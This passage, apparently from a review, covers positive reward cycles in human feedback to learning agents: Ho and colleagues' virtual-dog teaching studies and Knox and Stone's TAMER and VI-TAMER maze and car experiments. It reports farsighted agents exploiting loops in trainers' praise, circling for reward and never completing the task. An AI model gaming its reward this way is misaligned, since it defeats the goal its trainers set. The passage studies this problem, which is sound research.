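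A constant penalty in an episodic task can make failure give a higher return than reaching the goal. If each step gives a reward of −0.5 and reaching a goal 10 steps away gives 4, walking to the goal has a return of about −1.1, while falling into a pit on the next step has a return of −0.5.

### Praise for progress and nothing for retreat

Fido's owner gives him 1 for the step forward and 0 for the step back. At γ = 0.99, these rewards can be written as discounted changes in a score only if the far tile scores −50.25 and the near tile −49.75. If the door scores 0, the owner would then have to give Fido 49.75 on top of the prize for going in, which is the discounted reward he could have collected by staying outside. The owner gives no such reward. At γ = 1 no scores fit, because each circuit earns Fido 1, while the changes in score over a circuit must add up to 0.

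To keep the guarantee, an owner who gives 1.01 for the step forward would have to subtract 0.98 for the step back and add the prize separately. If she rewarded only changes in distance, going in and looping would both be worth 1, and a farsighted Fido would have no reason to prefer the door. A programmer can keep the reward for the task separate from the reward for progress, but a trainer sends both through the same two keys, so the agent receives one stream of numbers.

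The trainer would not have to keep her scores fixed for the whole session. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), Devlin and Kudenko extended the guarantee in 2012 to potentials that change over time, so she could raise her standards and still satisfy the condition. In 2022, Behboudian and colleagues proposed another method, which allows other forms of bonus but reduces them to zero by the end of training. A trainer could imitate this by phasing out her praise for intermediate steps.

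Anticipatory feedback makes it hard to balance praise for progress with penalties for retreat. The trainer praises Fido each time he repeats a promising step, but when he steps back, she may let it pass as a small lapse that he can easily correct. To avoid a positive cycle, she would have to cancel the earlier praise whenever he retreats, whichever route he takes back to where he was.

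## Do people create such loops, and do they remove them?

Ho and colleagues tested whether people take back their praise when a learner moves away from its goal. They showed people a virtual dog in a small garden on a computer screen and recorded the feedback they gave it for each step, including steps in the wrong direction. The researchers mainly wanted to learn what people think a reward is for, and they used positive reward cycles to find out.

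### Incentive or signal?

Ho and colleagues compare two hypotheses about why teachers give rewards. Under the incentive hypothesis, a teacher gives a biscuit because the learner likes biscuits and will do whatever brings more of them. Under the signal hypothesis, the teacher gives the biscuit to show that a step was right, and expects the learner to infer what she wants from such feedback. If parents give a two-year-old sweets for using the toilet, he might conclude that using the toilet is a good way to get sweets, or that it is the right thing to do because his parents rewarded it.

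Each hypothesis comes with a model of a learner. The models don't describe the teachers. They show which kind of learner a given pattern of feedback would succeed in teaching. The reward-maximising learner chooses the actions with the highest return. The signal-reading learner starts with a list of policies the teacher might have in mind and asks how likely her feedback would be under each of them. For feedback f, a number from −1 to 1, that likelihood is

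- 1/(1 + e^(−λf)) if the policy prescribes the action the learner took
- 1/(1 + e^(λf)) if it prescribes a different one

The number λ, which was 2 in the experiments, controls how strongly the learner responds to a given amount of feedback. The ratio of the upper expression to the lower one is e^(λf). Praise worth 0.5 therefore multiplies the odds of the policies that include the action by 2.7, a biscuit worth 1 multiplies them by 7.4, and silence leaves them unchanged.

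Suppose the signal reader is on the tile next to the door, where it can go left, right or down, and assigns each an equal probability of being correct. If it goes right and gets praise worth 0.5, the probability that right is correct rises from 33% to 58%. The same praise on the next visit raises it to 79%. The signal reader becomes more certain of the way to the door and has no reason to step back for more praise.

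A learner that treats feedback as a signal and one that treats it as an incentive behave alike when there is only one choice to make, such as whether to press a lever. They differ when the task has several steps and the learner can return to an earlier position. A teacher who uses praise as a signal can praise every correct step and scold every wrong one, regardless of the total reward around a loop. A teacher who uses it as an incentive should avoid rewarding the learner for going in circles, and should change her feedback if it starts to. Ho and colleagues therefore treat the loops people create, and especially the loops people fail to remove, as evidence against the incentive hypothesis.

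### Judging single moves

*Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, a 2015 conference paper by Ho, Littman and colleagues, reported the first two experiments. The setting was Fido's garden of nine tiles. Thirty-nine people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, judged all 24 possible moves from one tile to a neighbouring one.

The experimenters showed the moves in random order and described each as the work of a different dog, so that nobody would judge a move by what the same dog had done before. After each move, people set a slider that ran from a mild shock (−1) through "Bad dog", doing nothing and "Good dog!" to a few treats (+1). The experimenters told them that equal distances from the middle were equally good or bad for the dog.

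The researchers then added up the feedback for the six-step circuit along the path and back to the start through the flowerbeds. The dog would have earned 1.20 on average, and the total was positive for 36 of the 39 people.

These people's average response over all 24 moves was −0.03, statistically indistinguishable from zero, so they did not praise more than they punished. The loop arose because the circuit has four correct steps and two wrong ones.

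The researchers also grouped people by how similar their feedback was. One group of 17 praised correct steps and punished wrong ones, as the signal hypothesis predicts. Another 17 praised any step onto the path, even a step away from the house, and punished steps into the flowerbeds. The remaining five were a mixture. Only one person in the whole experiment gave feedback that would suit a reward-maximising dog.

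The people who praised every step on the path created a worse loop, because the dog could walk back and forth collecting praise in both directions. Most of them had understood the task. Before the task began, everyone had to write down what the dog should learn, and 12 of these 17 people mentioned the house. Ho and colleagues suggest that these people may have wanted to teach the dog to stay on the path before teaching it where to go, or that they expected the dog to tell path tiles from garden tiles.

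The trainers' feedback does not fit the simple signal hypothesis either. A learner that took all praise to mean "this was the right step" would learn from them to keep off the flowerbeds, but not which way to walk. Their loops are evidence against skilled use of incentives, but weaker evidence about whether people label each action as right or wrong.

The 2019 paper includes the same 39 people, so it does not independently confirm the 2015 result, but it analyses their answers differently. With another measure of similarity, the groups had 15, 16 and 8 members, so their exact sizes depend on the method.

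The researchers had also asked each person whether a dog would prefer certain sequences of punishments and rewards to nothing at all. In the new analysis, a longer loop counted only if the person's answers implied that the dog would find it worthwhile. By this standard, 36 of the 39 people created at least one of five possible loops. The 2015 count for the six-step circuit was also 36, but it was a different measure. When the researchers instead computed the best policy for a dog with a discount factor of 0.99, 38 of the 39 sets of feedback led it into a loop.

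The slider mixed physical feedback (shocks and biscuits) with verbal feedback (scolding and praise), which could have affected the results. Ho and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with 80 new people. Half used a scale of shock, tap, rub and biscuit, and the other half used harsh scolding, scolding, praise and strong praise. Thirty-six of the 40 people with the physical scale created a loop, as did 35 of the 40 with the verbal one. People apparently use biscuits and praise in much the same way, at least when the biscuits are imaginary.

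### Teaching a dog that improves

A teacher might create a loop early on and remove it later by phasing out her praise. In the second 2015 experiment, 37 people taught one dog over eight "game days". The researchers fixed the dog's moves in advance, so everyone saw the same behaviour. The dog did badly at first, improved over five days and walked the path perfectly on days six and seven. On day eight it made the six-step circuit through the flowerbeds.

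The circuit still earned 0.67 on average, and 24 of the 37 people gave it a positive total reward. They had reduced their praise for each correct step before the last one by about 0.03 a day, but on the final day such a step still earned about 0.65. They also knew that the dog had learned, since their daily ratings of its ability closely matched its real chance of making a correct move (average correlation 0.95).

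Two perfect days may be too few for a teacher to stop praising, so the researchers gave 41 other people a dog that was perfect for seven days before it made the circuit on day 12. By then the average had fallen to 0.19, not significantly different from zero. In *Teaching Agents with Evaluative Feedback*, a thesis that draws on the same experiment, Ho reports that 21 of the 41 people still gave the dog a net positive reward for the circuit. Seventeen had clearly reduced their praise over the perfect days, but only three of those had stopped it altogether.

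The circuit through the flowerbeds is also the easier loop to remove, because it includes two steps that people readily punish. On day 12, a correct step before the last one still received about 0.43. If a teacher gave that for a step forward and nothing for a step back on the path, a dog with a discount factor of 0.99 could earn a total reward of about 21 by walking back and forth forever, compared with at most 1 for entering the house. The experiment didn't show people that step back, so we don't know how they would have responded to it.

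Experience with real dogs did not reliably help. In the eight-day experiment, the 12 dog owners made the circuit more rewarding than the other 25 people (1.16 compared with 0.44). In the longer experiment, people who had trained dogs reduced their praise much more steeply than the others, but the difference in the circuit's reward on day 12 was not significant. Ho made many comparisons of this kind and found few significant differences, so even these two may be due to chance.

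### Teaching a learner that responds

The dogs in these experiments never exploited a loop, because the researchers had set their moves beforehand. In the 2019 paper's third set of experiments, people taught learners that changed their behaviour in response to feedback. Each of the three experiments had 180 participants, who were divided among six learners and chose from five buttons after each step. Training lasted ten game days, each ending when the learner reached the house or had taken ten steps.

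Four of the learners maximised reward. Two learned by trial and error, using a version of the Q-learning algorithm that controlled Sophie, the simulated kitchen robot. The other two were planners, which had a map of the garden, recorded the reward for each step and calculated the most rewarding route. Each type had a neutral version, which valued untried steps at zero, and an optimistic version, which gave them a high value and so tended to try them.

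The other two learners interpreted feedback as a signal. One initially treated all 2,592 possible policies as equally likely. The other considered only the 398 policies that would be best if each tile had a fixed value of +1, 0 or −1.

In one experiment the dogs took a random step 20% of the time, and in another they always did what they had learned. In the remaining experiment, a four-year-old boy took the dog's place and had to walk to the bathroom along a wooden floor without tracking mud onto a white carpet. His teachers could only praise or scold him.

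Before interpreting any failures, the researchers checked that the learners could be taught. They simulated 1,000 teachers for each learner under each of two fixed feedback strategies. Simulated teachers who gave a large reward for reaching the house and moderate punishments for entering the garden or walking backwards eventually taught all six learners. Those who rewarded each correct step and punished the others succeeded mainly with the signal readers.

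The human teachers got results like those of the second kind. They taught every type of learner to stay on the path, with no detectable difference between types in the experiments with random steps. They were significantly more likely to get the signal readers to complete the walk, defined as finishing a day in fewer than seven steps, and the gap widened over the ten days. This held for the boy and for the dogs, both with and without random steps. Many of the reward maximisers stayed on the path collecting praise instead of going into the house.

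Ho's thesis reports how many teachers had at least one perfect day in a similar experiment with dogs that never took random steps. On a perfect day, the dog reached the house in the minimum of four steps.

| Learner | Teachers with at least one perfect day |
|---|---|
| Signal reader, all policies equally likely | 31 of 31 |
| Signal reader, only policies based on tile values | 26 of 28 |
| Trial-and-error reward maximiser, neutral | 26 of 30 |
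| Planning reward maximiser, neutral | 21 of 30 |
| Planning reward maximiser, optimistic | 10 of 25 |
| Trial-and-error reward maximiser, optimistic | 2 of 30 |

The neutral trial-and-error dog did nearly as well as the signal readers. Ho and colleagues (2019) explain that such a learner succeeds because it is poor at maximising reward. It repeats whatever has already earned reward, so if it finds the four-step route early, it may never discover that a loop earns more. The optimistic learners and the planners explore or calculate more thoroughly, so they are more likely to find the loop. In all three 2019 experiments, people had less success with planners than with trial-and-error learners, although the planners improved faster in the experiment with the boy. People also had less success with optimistic learners than with neutral ones in both dog experiments, but the results for the boy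 were mixed.

### Did the teachers adapt?

A teacher who intended her praise as an incentive could have seen the dog turn back at the door, realised why, and praised it less. The 2019 paper finds no sign that people did this on average. In all three experiments, reward maximisers received about as much praise for the correct steps before the last one as signal readers did. In one experiment, planners received slightly more than trial-and-error learners, although planners are better at exploiting praise. Praise declined a little over the ten days for every type of learner.

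Ho's thesis reaches a different conclusion about dogs that never took random steps. Several teachers wrote afterwards that they had realised the dog was trying to get more rewards and that they had changed the size of the rewards. Ho aligned the records by each dog's first perfect day and found that teachers of reward maximisers had reduced their praise along the path until, on average, the loops disappeared. He concluded that people do change strategy when they can see plainly from the dog's behaviour what it has learned, and that random steps hide this.

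The two findings are compatible because they concern different groups of people. Ho's analysis leaves out anyone whose dog never had a perfect day, which was 56 of the 115 people who taught reward maximisers. People who kept rewarding a loop were the most likely to be left out. The analysis therefore shows that some people can notice a loop and remove it, but overstates how common this is. The 2019 comparison includes everyone, so it could miss a minority who adapted. It measures only praise for correct steps, so it could also miss teachers who broke a loop by punishing retreat more harshly. The experiments differ too, in that the optimistic learners in the 2019 paper started with higher expectations.

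Ho also asked people whether they would prefer $500 for certain or a 15% chance of $1,000,000, a rough test of whether someone thinks a problem through. Those who chose the gamble were more likely to succeed in training the reward-maximising dogs. Ho takes this as a hint that changing strategy requires deliberate thought. That would fit the written comments, but a single question is weak evidence.

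### Other explanations for the loops

The loops alone are not enough to show that people are communicating. People may instead mean their praise as an incentive but assume a short-sighted learner, which would not exploit the loop. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this in the 2015 paper, noting that the two kinds of learner behave identically if the reward maximiser gives little weight to future reward.

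Their answer relies on the questions about what dogs prefer. According to the 2015 paper, 92% of people said that a dog would rather have two scoldings followed by four rounds of praise than nothing. If a scolding is worth −0.5 and praise 0.5, the sequence is worth more than nothing only if

−0.5 − 0.5γ + 0.5γ² + 0.5γ³ + 0.5γ⁴ + 0.5γ⁵ > 0

This simplifies to γ² + γ⁴ > 1, which holds when γ is above about 0.79. So most people appear to assume the dog is patient enough to find the circuit worthwhile.

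This answer is only partly convincing. People judged whether a dog would like a sequence of events, not whether it would walk away from a door to bring that sequence about, and they could have done so by counting four pleasant events and two unpleasant ones. The live experiments are better evidence, because people could watch the learner turn back, and most still did not change their feedback enough to remove the loop. A teacher who had assumed that the dog considered only immediate rewards had ten days to find out otherwise, although random steps would have made the pattern harder to see.

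Another possibility is that people intend an incentive and fail to foresee the loop. Ho and colleagues reply that people keep the loop going even when a learner is exploiting it. But they might persist because they still haven't worked out what is wrong. The 2019 paper itself notes that positive reward cycles are a common mistake among people who understand reinforcement learning. The designers of the circling bicycle, for example, meant their reward as an incentive rather than as communication, and they still created a loop. A loop therefore shows that someone has not designed a good incentive, but not whether they were trying to.

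The signal hypothesis better fits the pattern of feedback. It predicts praise for correct steps and punishment for wrong ones, including steps back along the path, and one of the largest coherent groups gave feedback this way. But an incentive designer who overlooked loops might give the same feedback, because it is a natural first attempt at shaping.

People may also enjoy giving praise, or dislike withholding it from a dog that is trying. The 2019 paper mentions that teachers may have motives of their own, but it doesn't model them and leaves the question to future work. In the first experiment, people used the negative half of the slider as freely as the positive half, which counts against a simple fondness for praise. The later experiments are less clear, because people kept praising a dog that had long since mastered the walk. Their praise also used nothing up, whereas an owner handing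 out real biscuits has a reason to stop.

Ho and colleagues point out that a biscuit can signal "correct" partly because dogs like biscuits, and that nobody would expect a shock to mean "well done", so they do not claim that people treat praise as an arbitrary symbol. They also accept that people may mix the two strategies or use others. Their evidence is strong that most people do not design feedback for a farsighted reward maximiser, and moderately strong that they mean it as a comment on the action.

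### Why people leave loops in place

If a teacher means her praise as a comment on the dog's behavior, a loop gives her no reason to change her feedback. The step forward is as correct the fifth time as it was the first, so withholding praise would tell the dog something false.

The learner's behaviour also makes the problem hard to recognise. A dog that exploits the loop between two path tiles has learned to keep off the flowerbeds, which is most of the lesson. In the live experiments, most types of learner kept to the path about equally well, so a teacher would have thought the dog was nearly trained and needed a bit more practice.

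Preventing these loops takes effort even for a teacher who understands the problem. *Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) describes a trainer who feeds a pigeon for each step toward a button. As with Fido, steps away from the goal become worthwhile, so the trainer must punish them and then watch for any other actions that now bring extra reward. The number of corrections grows with the number of stages in the task. A trainer must also be able to foresee the loops to prevent them.

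The 2017 paper argues that a learner benefits from reading feedback as information, too. In its example, a mentor praises Allen for writing in short, clear sentences, and Allen keeps writing this way after he graduates and the mentor no longer reads his work. If he had only wanted the praise, he would have had no reason to continue once it stopped. The argument is theoretical, and the paper's direct evidence on loops comes from the 2015 experiments.

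### Later work on feedback as communication

Punishment can separate the message from the incentive, because it can carry a message without leaving the offender worse off. Across four experiments, *Punishment* found that people expect such punishments to work as well as ones that do leave the offender worse off, and in some situations prefer them. People also expected learners to learn more from a punishment when its intended meaning was easier to infer. These results support the idea that people see punishment as communication, but the experiments tested people's expectations and not whether learners would change their behaviour.

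In *Exploring Teaching with Evaluative Feedback*, Sarin and Cushman (2023) started from the signal hypothesis and asked how teachers decide what feedback to give. They showed 243 people 64 objects that differed in six features, such as shape, colour and pattern. One object was worth 100 points and the rest 1 each. The teachers knew which object was valuable and had to guide a learner to it by rating each of the learner's choices from "very bad" to "very good".

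The learner was a program with three versions. On the third choice, every version picked an object that had the right shape and colour but was wrong in the other four features. On the fourth choice, every version again got two features right, but not the same two:

| Features right on the fourth choice | Average rating (−2 to 2) |
|---|---|
| Shape and pattern | −0.27 |
| Colour and pattern | −0.93 |
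| Tone and pattern | −1.32 |

The objects were equally close to the target and worth the same number of points, yet the ratings differed significantly. Shape had been right on the two previous choices and colour only on the one before. Teachers gave the highest ratings to the learner that kept the feature it had got right twice, and the lowest to the one that dropped both. Sarin and Cushman conclude that teachers try to establish common ground with a learner before moving on, and that they think about what it probably believes.

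This doesn't fit the assumption that a trainer gives a fixed reward for each action in each state. In this task, the same quality of choice earned different feedback depending on what the learner had done before, and teachers gave lower feedback to a learner whose choices got worse. An owner who did that consistently with Fido would punish him for moving away from the door. But the experiment had no path to walk back along and no learner that tried to collect praise, so it does not show whether people would punish retreat enough to remove the net reward from a loop.

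## When does an agent exploit the loops instead of finishing the task?

Most people who taught the virtual dogs gave feedback that contained loops, but some dogs exploited the loops while others went into the house. Knox and Stone investigated why by varying how much the agent discounted future reward, what happened after it reached the goal, and how thoroughly it planned. Their agents learned from live trainers or from records of earlier trainers.

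### How TAMER learns from key presses

All of these agents use TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement") to learn what their trainer approves of. When a programmed reward arrives at the end of a long task, a learning algorithm has to work out which of the many earlier actions led to it. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, argue that an attentive trainer largely solves this problem for the agent. She can judge an action by its likely long-term effects and respond within a second or so, so the agent only has to predict her feedback on what it has just done, which is easier.

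Trainers take time to react, and the agent may have moved on by the time a key press arrives. TAMER therefore divides each press among recent actions. The designer chooses a probability density f(x) for the delay x between an action and the trainer's response. An action that began b seconds before the press and ended e seconds before it receives the share

c = ∫ f(x) dx, from x = e to x = b

Each recent action's share of the credit is the probability that the trainer was responding to it, and the shares add up to 1. In the simulated car task, the car acted about every 0.15 seconds, and the designers treated any delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds as equally likely. If a press arrives just as an action ends, that action gets no credit, because nobody reacts that fast. The action before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each.

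TAMER then adjusts its model of the trainer, which predicts her feedback for any action in any state. It moves its prediction for an action part of the way toward the feedback the action received. In the later maze experiments, the prediction moved by about a fifth of the difference, so two rewards of +1 would take it from 0 to about 0.2 and then to about 0.36. Praise in one square also slightly raises the predictions for neighbouring squares, because the model generalises.

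The agent takes the action with the highest prediction. It rarely needs to try actions at random, because if a trainer keeps punishing an action, that action's prediction eventually falls below another's, and the agent tries the other one instead.

TAMER agents differ in how they treat silence. The 2009 version changed its model only when feedback arrived, because a silent trainer might be distracted or satisfied. Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020), in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, note that in several TAMER studies people gave plenty of feedback early on and very little later. In the maze experiments, the model instead counted silence as a reward of 0, so a trainer could weaken a loop by no longer praising it. Each silent visit would cut the predicted reward by about a fifth.

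People who knew nothing about the algorithm trained TAMER agents quickly. In the 2009 study, nine people taught agents to play Tetris, and by the third game the agents were clearing about 66 lines on average. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm that Knox and Stone tried reached about 30 lines after hundreds of games.

TAMER's discount factor is 0 because its designers thought trainers already took the future into account with each button press. They did not discuss loops, so the protection against them was a by-product. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), which introduced COACH, notes that because a TAMER agent considers only the next reward, it can treat the feedback for an action as an estimate of that action's long-term value.

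### Adding a discount factor with VI-TAMER

VI-TAMER keeps TAMER's model of the trainer but lets the designer choose γ. "VI" stands for value iteration, a standard planning method for an agent that knows which state each action leads to. The agent repeatedly recalculates the value of every state:

V(s) ← max [R(s, a) + γV(s′)]

R(s, a) is the reward that the model predicts for action a in state s, s′ is the next state, and "max" selects the best action. When γ = 0, the second term disappears and the agent behaves like a TAMER agent. When γ is near 1, it looks for the route that brings the most total praise.

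Knox and Stone needed an agent that planned well. If an agent plans badly, nobody can tell whether it missed the goal because of its learning objective or its planning. In a maze of 30 squares, VI-TAMER recalculated all the values about 40 times per move, so it caught up with any change in the trainer's feedback within a few moves.

Earlier designers habitually chose low values of γ, and this choice had attracted so little attention that Knox and Stone learned the values used in three of the publications only by writing to the researchers. Knox and Stone regard their experimental results as the justification that the choice had lacked.

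### Nineteen trainers and a car in a valley

In the car task, a simulated car starts between two steep hills and has to rock back and forth until it has enough momentum to reach the top of one. Knox and Stone fitted a fixed reward model to the records from each of 19 people who had trained TAMER agents on this task. New agents then learned from each model for 4,000 attempts, at 15 values of γ between 0 and 1. An attempt ended after 400 steps if the car had not reached the top. No person took part at this stage, so the reward model did not change in response to the agent's behavior.

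At γ = 1, the car got the worst possible result with all 19 models, using all 400 steps in each of the last 500 attempts. The same happened with 18 of the 19 models at γ = 0.99. Yet with every model, the car earned more predicted reward per attempt at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. Knox and Stone watched five of the agents at γ = 1, and each repeated roughly the same circuit until time ran out.

The agents at γ = 1 performed well at first, for a period that varied from model to model, and then quickly fell to the worst possible score. A designer who stopped training early would have seen a capable agent and had no warning of the collapse.

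This design uses the same feedback from each trainer at every γ, so differences in performance can't come from differences in the feedback. A weakness is that all 19 people had trained agents with γ = 0, so they had never seen an agent exploit a loop.

The models learned only from moments when the trainer pressed a key, which may also have made loops more likely. If a trainer praised good moves and ignored bad ones, her model would learn nothing from her silence and might predict praise almost everywhere. An agent that expects a reward at nearly every step has a reason to avoid the goal, just as it does when a trainer gives a constant bonus.

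### Forty-two trainers and a maze

In the next experiment, Knox and Stone had people train agents live at the discount factor under test, so that the trainers could see the effects of their feedback. The trainers, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, taught "Kermitbot", a simulated robot frog, to find water in the 30-square maze. The shortest route took 19 moves, and the robot moved about every 0.8 seconds. Each trainer watched instructions, steered the robot to the water three times and practised training it before the real session. Those whose robots performed in the top half earned 25% more.

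Knox and Stone randomly assigned people to train agents with a γ of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. Each session ended when the agent had reached the water five times or taken 300 steps. After they removed incomplete records and people who gave almost no feedback, 42 trainers remained.

Success fell as γ rose. Compared with γ = 0, significantly fewer agents reached the water all five times at γ = 1 (p = 0.0006, the probability of a gap at least that large if γ made no difference) and at γ = 0.9 (p = 0.0325), but the difference at γ = 0.7 was not significant (p = 0.4444). These p-values imply that all 10 agents succeeded at γ = 0, 7 of 8 at γ = 0.7, 5 of 10 at γ = 0.9 and 1 of 7 at γ = 1.

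The researchers then checked each trainer's fitted reward model for positive reward cycles, which are sequences of moves that return to their starting square with a net gain. They could check this exactly because the maze has separate squares. Of the 42 models, 35 (83.3%) contained at least one cycle.

| Discount factor γ during training | Trainers | Models with a positive reward cycle |
|---|---|---|
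| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.7 | 8 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 7 | 5 |
| 1 | 7 | 5 |

All ten people who trained an agent with γ = 0 created a loop, and all ten agents learned the task anyway. An agent with γ = 0 considers only immediate reward, so it does not follow a loop whose benefit comes only later. With the same ten reward models, an undiscounted agent would have stayed in the maze forever.

Some published figures differ from 83.3%. *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2013) reports that 66.7% of these trainers created a loop. In the other accounts, 66.7% is the share who gave more positive than negative reward, so the two figures were probably confused.

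A loop in a fitted model does not exactly reflect what the trainer would reward, because the model spreads some praise to neighbouring squares and describes the feedback as it stood at the end of the session, which the trainer might have gone on to change. Loops also form easily. A robot that walks into a wall stays where it is, so a single praised bump counts as a loop.

### Trainers under pressure

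In the maze, at each value of γ, every agent that never reached the water had a higher ratio of positive to negative reward than every agent that reached it at least once. Knox and Stone point out that this would be very puzzling without the idea of loops, since one would expect successful agents to receive more positive reward.

The balance of feedback also changed with γ. All the trainers gave mostly positive reward at γ = 0, as did 5 of the 8 at γ = 0.7, but most gave mostly negative reward at γ = 0.99 and γ = 1. The researchers suggest that generous trainers fail at high γ, leaving only stricter ones among the successes, and that trainers change their feedback when the agent responds badly to it. One person training an agent at γ = 0.9 wrote that the robot hardly responded to reward and that "Only [the punishment] key stroke worked."

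People can adapt to some extent, as Ho found when teachers of the virtual dogs reduced their praise. But adaptation was not enough, because half of the trainers who gave mostly negative reward still created a loop. The seven trainers whose models had no loop all gave less than 0.63 units of positive reward for each unit of negative reward.

A trainer who used only punishment would remove every loop, and in this maze an agent with a high γ would then find the shortest way out. Knox and Stone reject this as a general method because it works only if every way of ending the task is a success, and they want the trainer to decide which endings are good.

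### When the goal is not the end

In the continuing version of Knox and Stone's maze, reaching the water returns the agent to the start instead of cutting off its reward.

Fido's walk shows why this helps. Suppose he is on the tile next to the door, γ is 0.99, and his owner gives him a reward of 1 for every step forward, including the step through the door. If the episode ends at the door, going in is worth 1 and pacing back and forth is worth 49.75. If he instead reappears on the far tile whenever he goes in, he can earn 1 at every step, which is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, about twice as much as pacing.

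The loop still exists, and Fido still gains by following it, but now he gains more by finishing. At a high γ, the better choice is roughly the one that earns more reward per step, so a trainer could still make looping the better choice by rewarding mostly the early steps. If she gave 1 for each of the first three steps of a 19-step route and nothing after that, the full route would earn about 0.16 per step, while pacing between two of the early squares would earn 0.5.

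The researchers repeated the maze experiment with this continuing task and 107 usable trainers. The results were very different:

- At γ = 0.9, 14 of 20 agents reached the water five times, compared with half in the episodic version.
- At γ = 0.99, 19 of 23 did, the highest rate of any group.
- At γ = 1, 12 of 23 did, compared with 1 of 7 in the episodic version.

Success was similar at every γ below 1, with no significant differences. The poorer result at γ = 1 is unsurprising, because in a task that never ends, any policy that keeps earning praise has an unlimited return, so the agent can't tell which policy is best. However, the p-value for the difference between γ = 0.99 and γ = 1 was just above the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.0574).

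The link between failure and praise also disappeared. At γ of 0.9 or less, successful agents now received a larger share of positive reward than unsuccessful ones. Knox and Stone describe the agents at γ = 0.99 as the first to learn successfully from human reward while giving substantial weight to the distant future. An earlier project had also used 0.99, but its time steps were so short that the agent looked only a few seconds ahead.

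### What short-sighted learning gives up

If agents with γ = 0 and γ = 0.99 learn the maze equally well, a designer might as well choose the simpler, myopic agent (γ = 0). But a farsighted agent can learn the task's goal, not just which move to make in each square. A myopic agent can't work out a route from a reward given only at the goal.

*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) illustrates this drawback with an experiment in a grid of 100 squares. It compared TAMER with a version of COACH and with Q-learning, the algorithm that controlled Sophie. When the feedback was ordinary reward, TAMER did poorly and the other two learned well.

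People may not give feedback about goals, however. A trainer may simply give +1 for each move she would have made and −1 for any other, and Knox and Stone say their participants' own descriptions support this. Such feedback specifies a route but not its purpose.

The researchers tested what the agents had learned, using only those that had reached the water five times in the continuing maze. First they started each agent from ten squares off the shortest route. At γ = 0.99, 18 of the 19 successful agents reached the water from all ten within 100 steps, and agents trained at lower values of γ did so less often. The agents may have had different amounts of practice in those squares, which could explain some of the difference.

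In a harder test, the researchers blocked the square two below the goal, closing the usual route. They also set the predicted reward for moving into the blocked square to 0, because the trainer had never judged such a move. At γ = 0.99, 9 of the 19 agents found another way to the water. Only 1 of 14 did at γ = 0.9 and 1 of 12 at γ = 1, and none did at values below 0.9.

This is good evidence that a farsighted agent can learn more than a fixed route from human feedback, but the success was modest, since 10 of the 19 best-placed agents failed to find the detour. Knox and Stone raise the possibility that such an agent could find a better policy than its trainer had in mind. A myopic agent can't do this by planning, because it only repeats the trainer's judgement of the next move.

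### When the agent plans only nearby

VI-TAMER recalculates the value of every state, which is possible with 30 squares but not in tasks with millions of states. Many learning algorithms concentrate on states close to the agent. Knox and Stone tested this approach with aVI-TAMER, which simulates possible routes of 40 moves from the agent's current position and updates only the states along them. It chooses the routes with a search method used in programs that play Go. Knox and Stone set γ to 0.99 for all the agents.

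Even in the continuing task, the local planner did much worse than VI-TAMER. The median local planner took 250 steps to first reach the water, compared with 70 for VI-TAMER. Significantly fewer local planners reached the water ten times (p = 0.0001). The two groups had 19 and 22 trainers.

Knox and Stone attribute this to a new problem with praise. All state values start at 0. When the trainer praises the agent's first few moves, the values of nearby squares rise, while distant squares stay at 0 because the agent has not updated them. The agent then rates the start of the maze as the best place to be, and if it stays there, it collects more feedback about the same squares. It gets no feedback about the squares near the goal until it goes there, so it has to reach the goal before it can learn the values that would guide it there.

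Maps of the values that the two planners calculated from the same training records support the explanation. Many squares far from the agent's path still had a value of 0 under the local planner. VI-TAMER also made far more updates per move, 4,800 compared with the local planner's median of 589. Knox and Stone doubt that the difference in updates mattered much, because even four times as many would have extended the local planner's full search by less than one move.

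One common remedy is to start with high values for unfamiliar states, so that the agent explores them. This would be hard on a trainer, who would see the agent repeatedly do things she had punished. Knox and Stone add that her feedback keeps changing the reward model. If the agent resets its values high after every change, it loses what it has learned, and if it sets them high only once, the effect soon wears off. The later article suggests milder optimism, or starting from an estimate of the average reward, but the researchers did not test either.

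The local planner did about as well in the continuing version of the maze as in the episodic version, although agents in the continuing version seemed less likely to get worse after finding the shortest route. Of the 11 agents that found it early in the continuing version, 4 later got worse, compared with 7 of 9 in the episodic version (p = 0.0923).

Making the task continuing helped more in the car task, where the agent also updated mainly nearby states. With the same 19 fixed reward models, the continuing version did significantly better at every γ from 0.3 upwards, and at γ = 0.99 the car reached the top about 153 steps sooner on average. But performance still declined above γ = 0.7 and was especially poor above 0.9. The best value, 0.7, beat γ = 0 by only 8.4 steps, which was not significant.

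### A pit near the start

In Knox and Stone's earlier experiments, the maze could end only in success, at the water. In their last experiment, they added a black pit closer to the start than the water, to represent tasks in which failing is quicker than succeeding, such as driving somewhere without crashing. Reaching either the pit or the water returned the agent to the start in the continuing version and ended the episode in the episodic version. Punishment alone would no longer work in the episodic version, because an agent could escape it fastest by jumping into the pit.

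Between 14 and 16 trainers taught each of four kinds of agent, which used either VI-TAMER or the local planner in either an episodic or a continuing task. All four used γ = 0.99. VI-TAMER in the continuing task did best. It did significantly better than VI-TAMER in the episodic task on all three measures: whether the agent reached the water ten times, how many rounds it finished and how soon it first succeeded. Its lead over the local planner in the continuing task was smaller and was significant on only one measure.

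Surprisingly, the local planner did better than VI-TAMER in the episodic task. Significantly more of its agents reached the water ten times (p = 0.0365), though the two planners took about equally long to reach it the first time. VI-TAMER found the loops in its trainers' feedback and stayed in them. Knox and Stone suspect that the local planner, being weaker, was less likely to find such loops.

Something similar happened with the virtual dogs, where the neutral trial-and-error learner often reached the house because it was poor at maximising reward. The pit may also have helped the local planner by drawing it away from the start, which earned it feedback on squares it would not otherwise have visited. With so few trainers, the experiment can't separate these explanations. If Knox and Stone are right, a designer who tests a flawed learning objective with a weak algorithm may be satisfied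 with the result, then see performance drop after switching to a better one.

### How far the recommendation reaches

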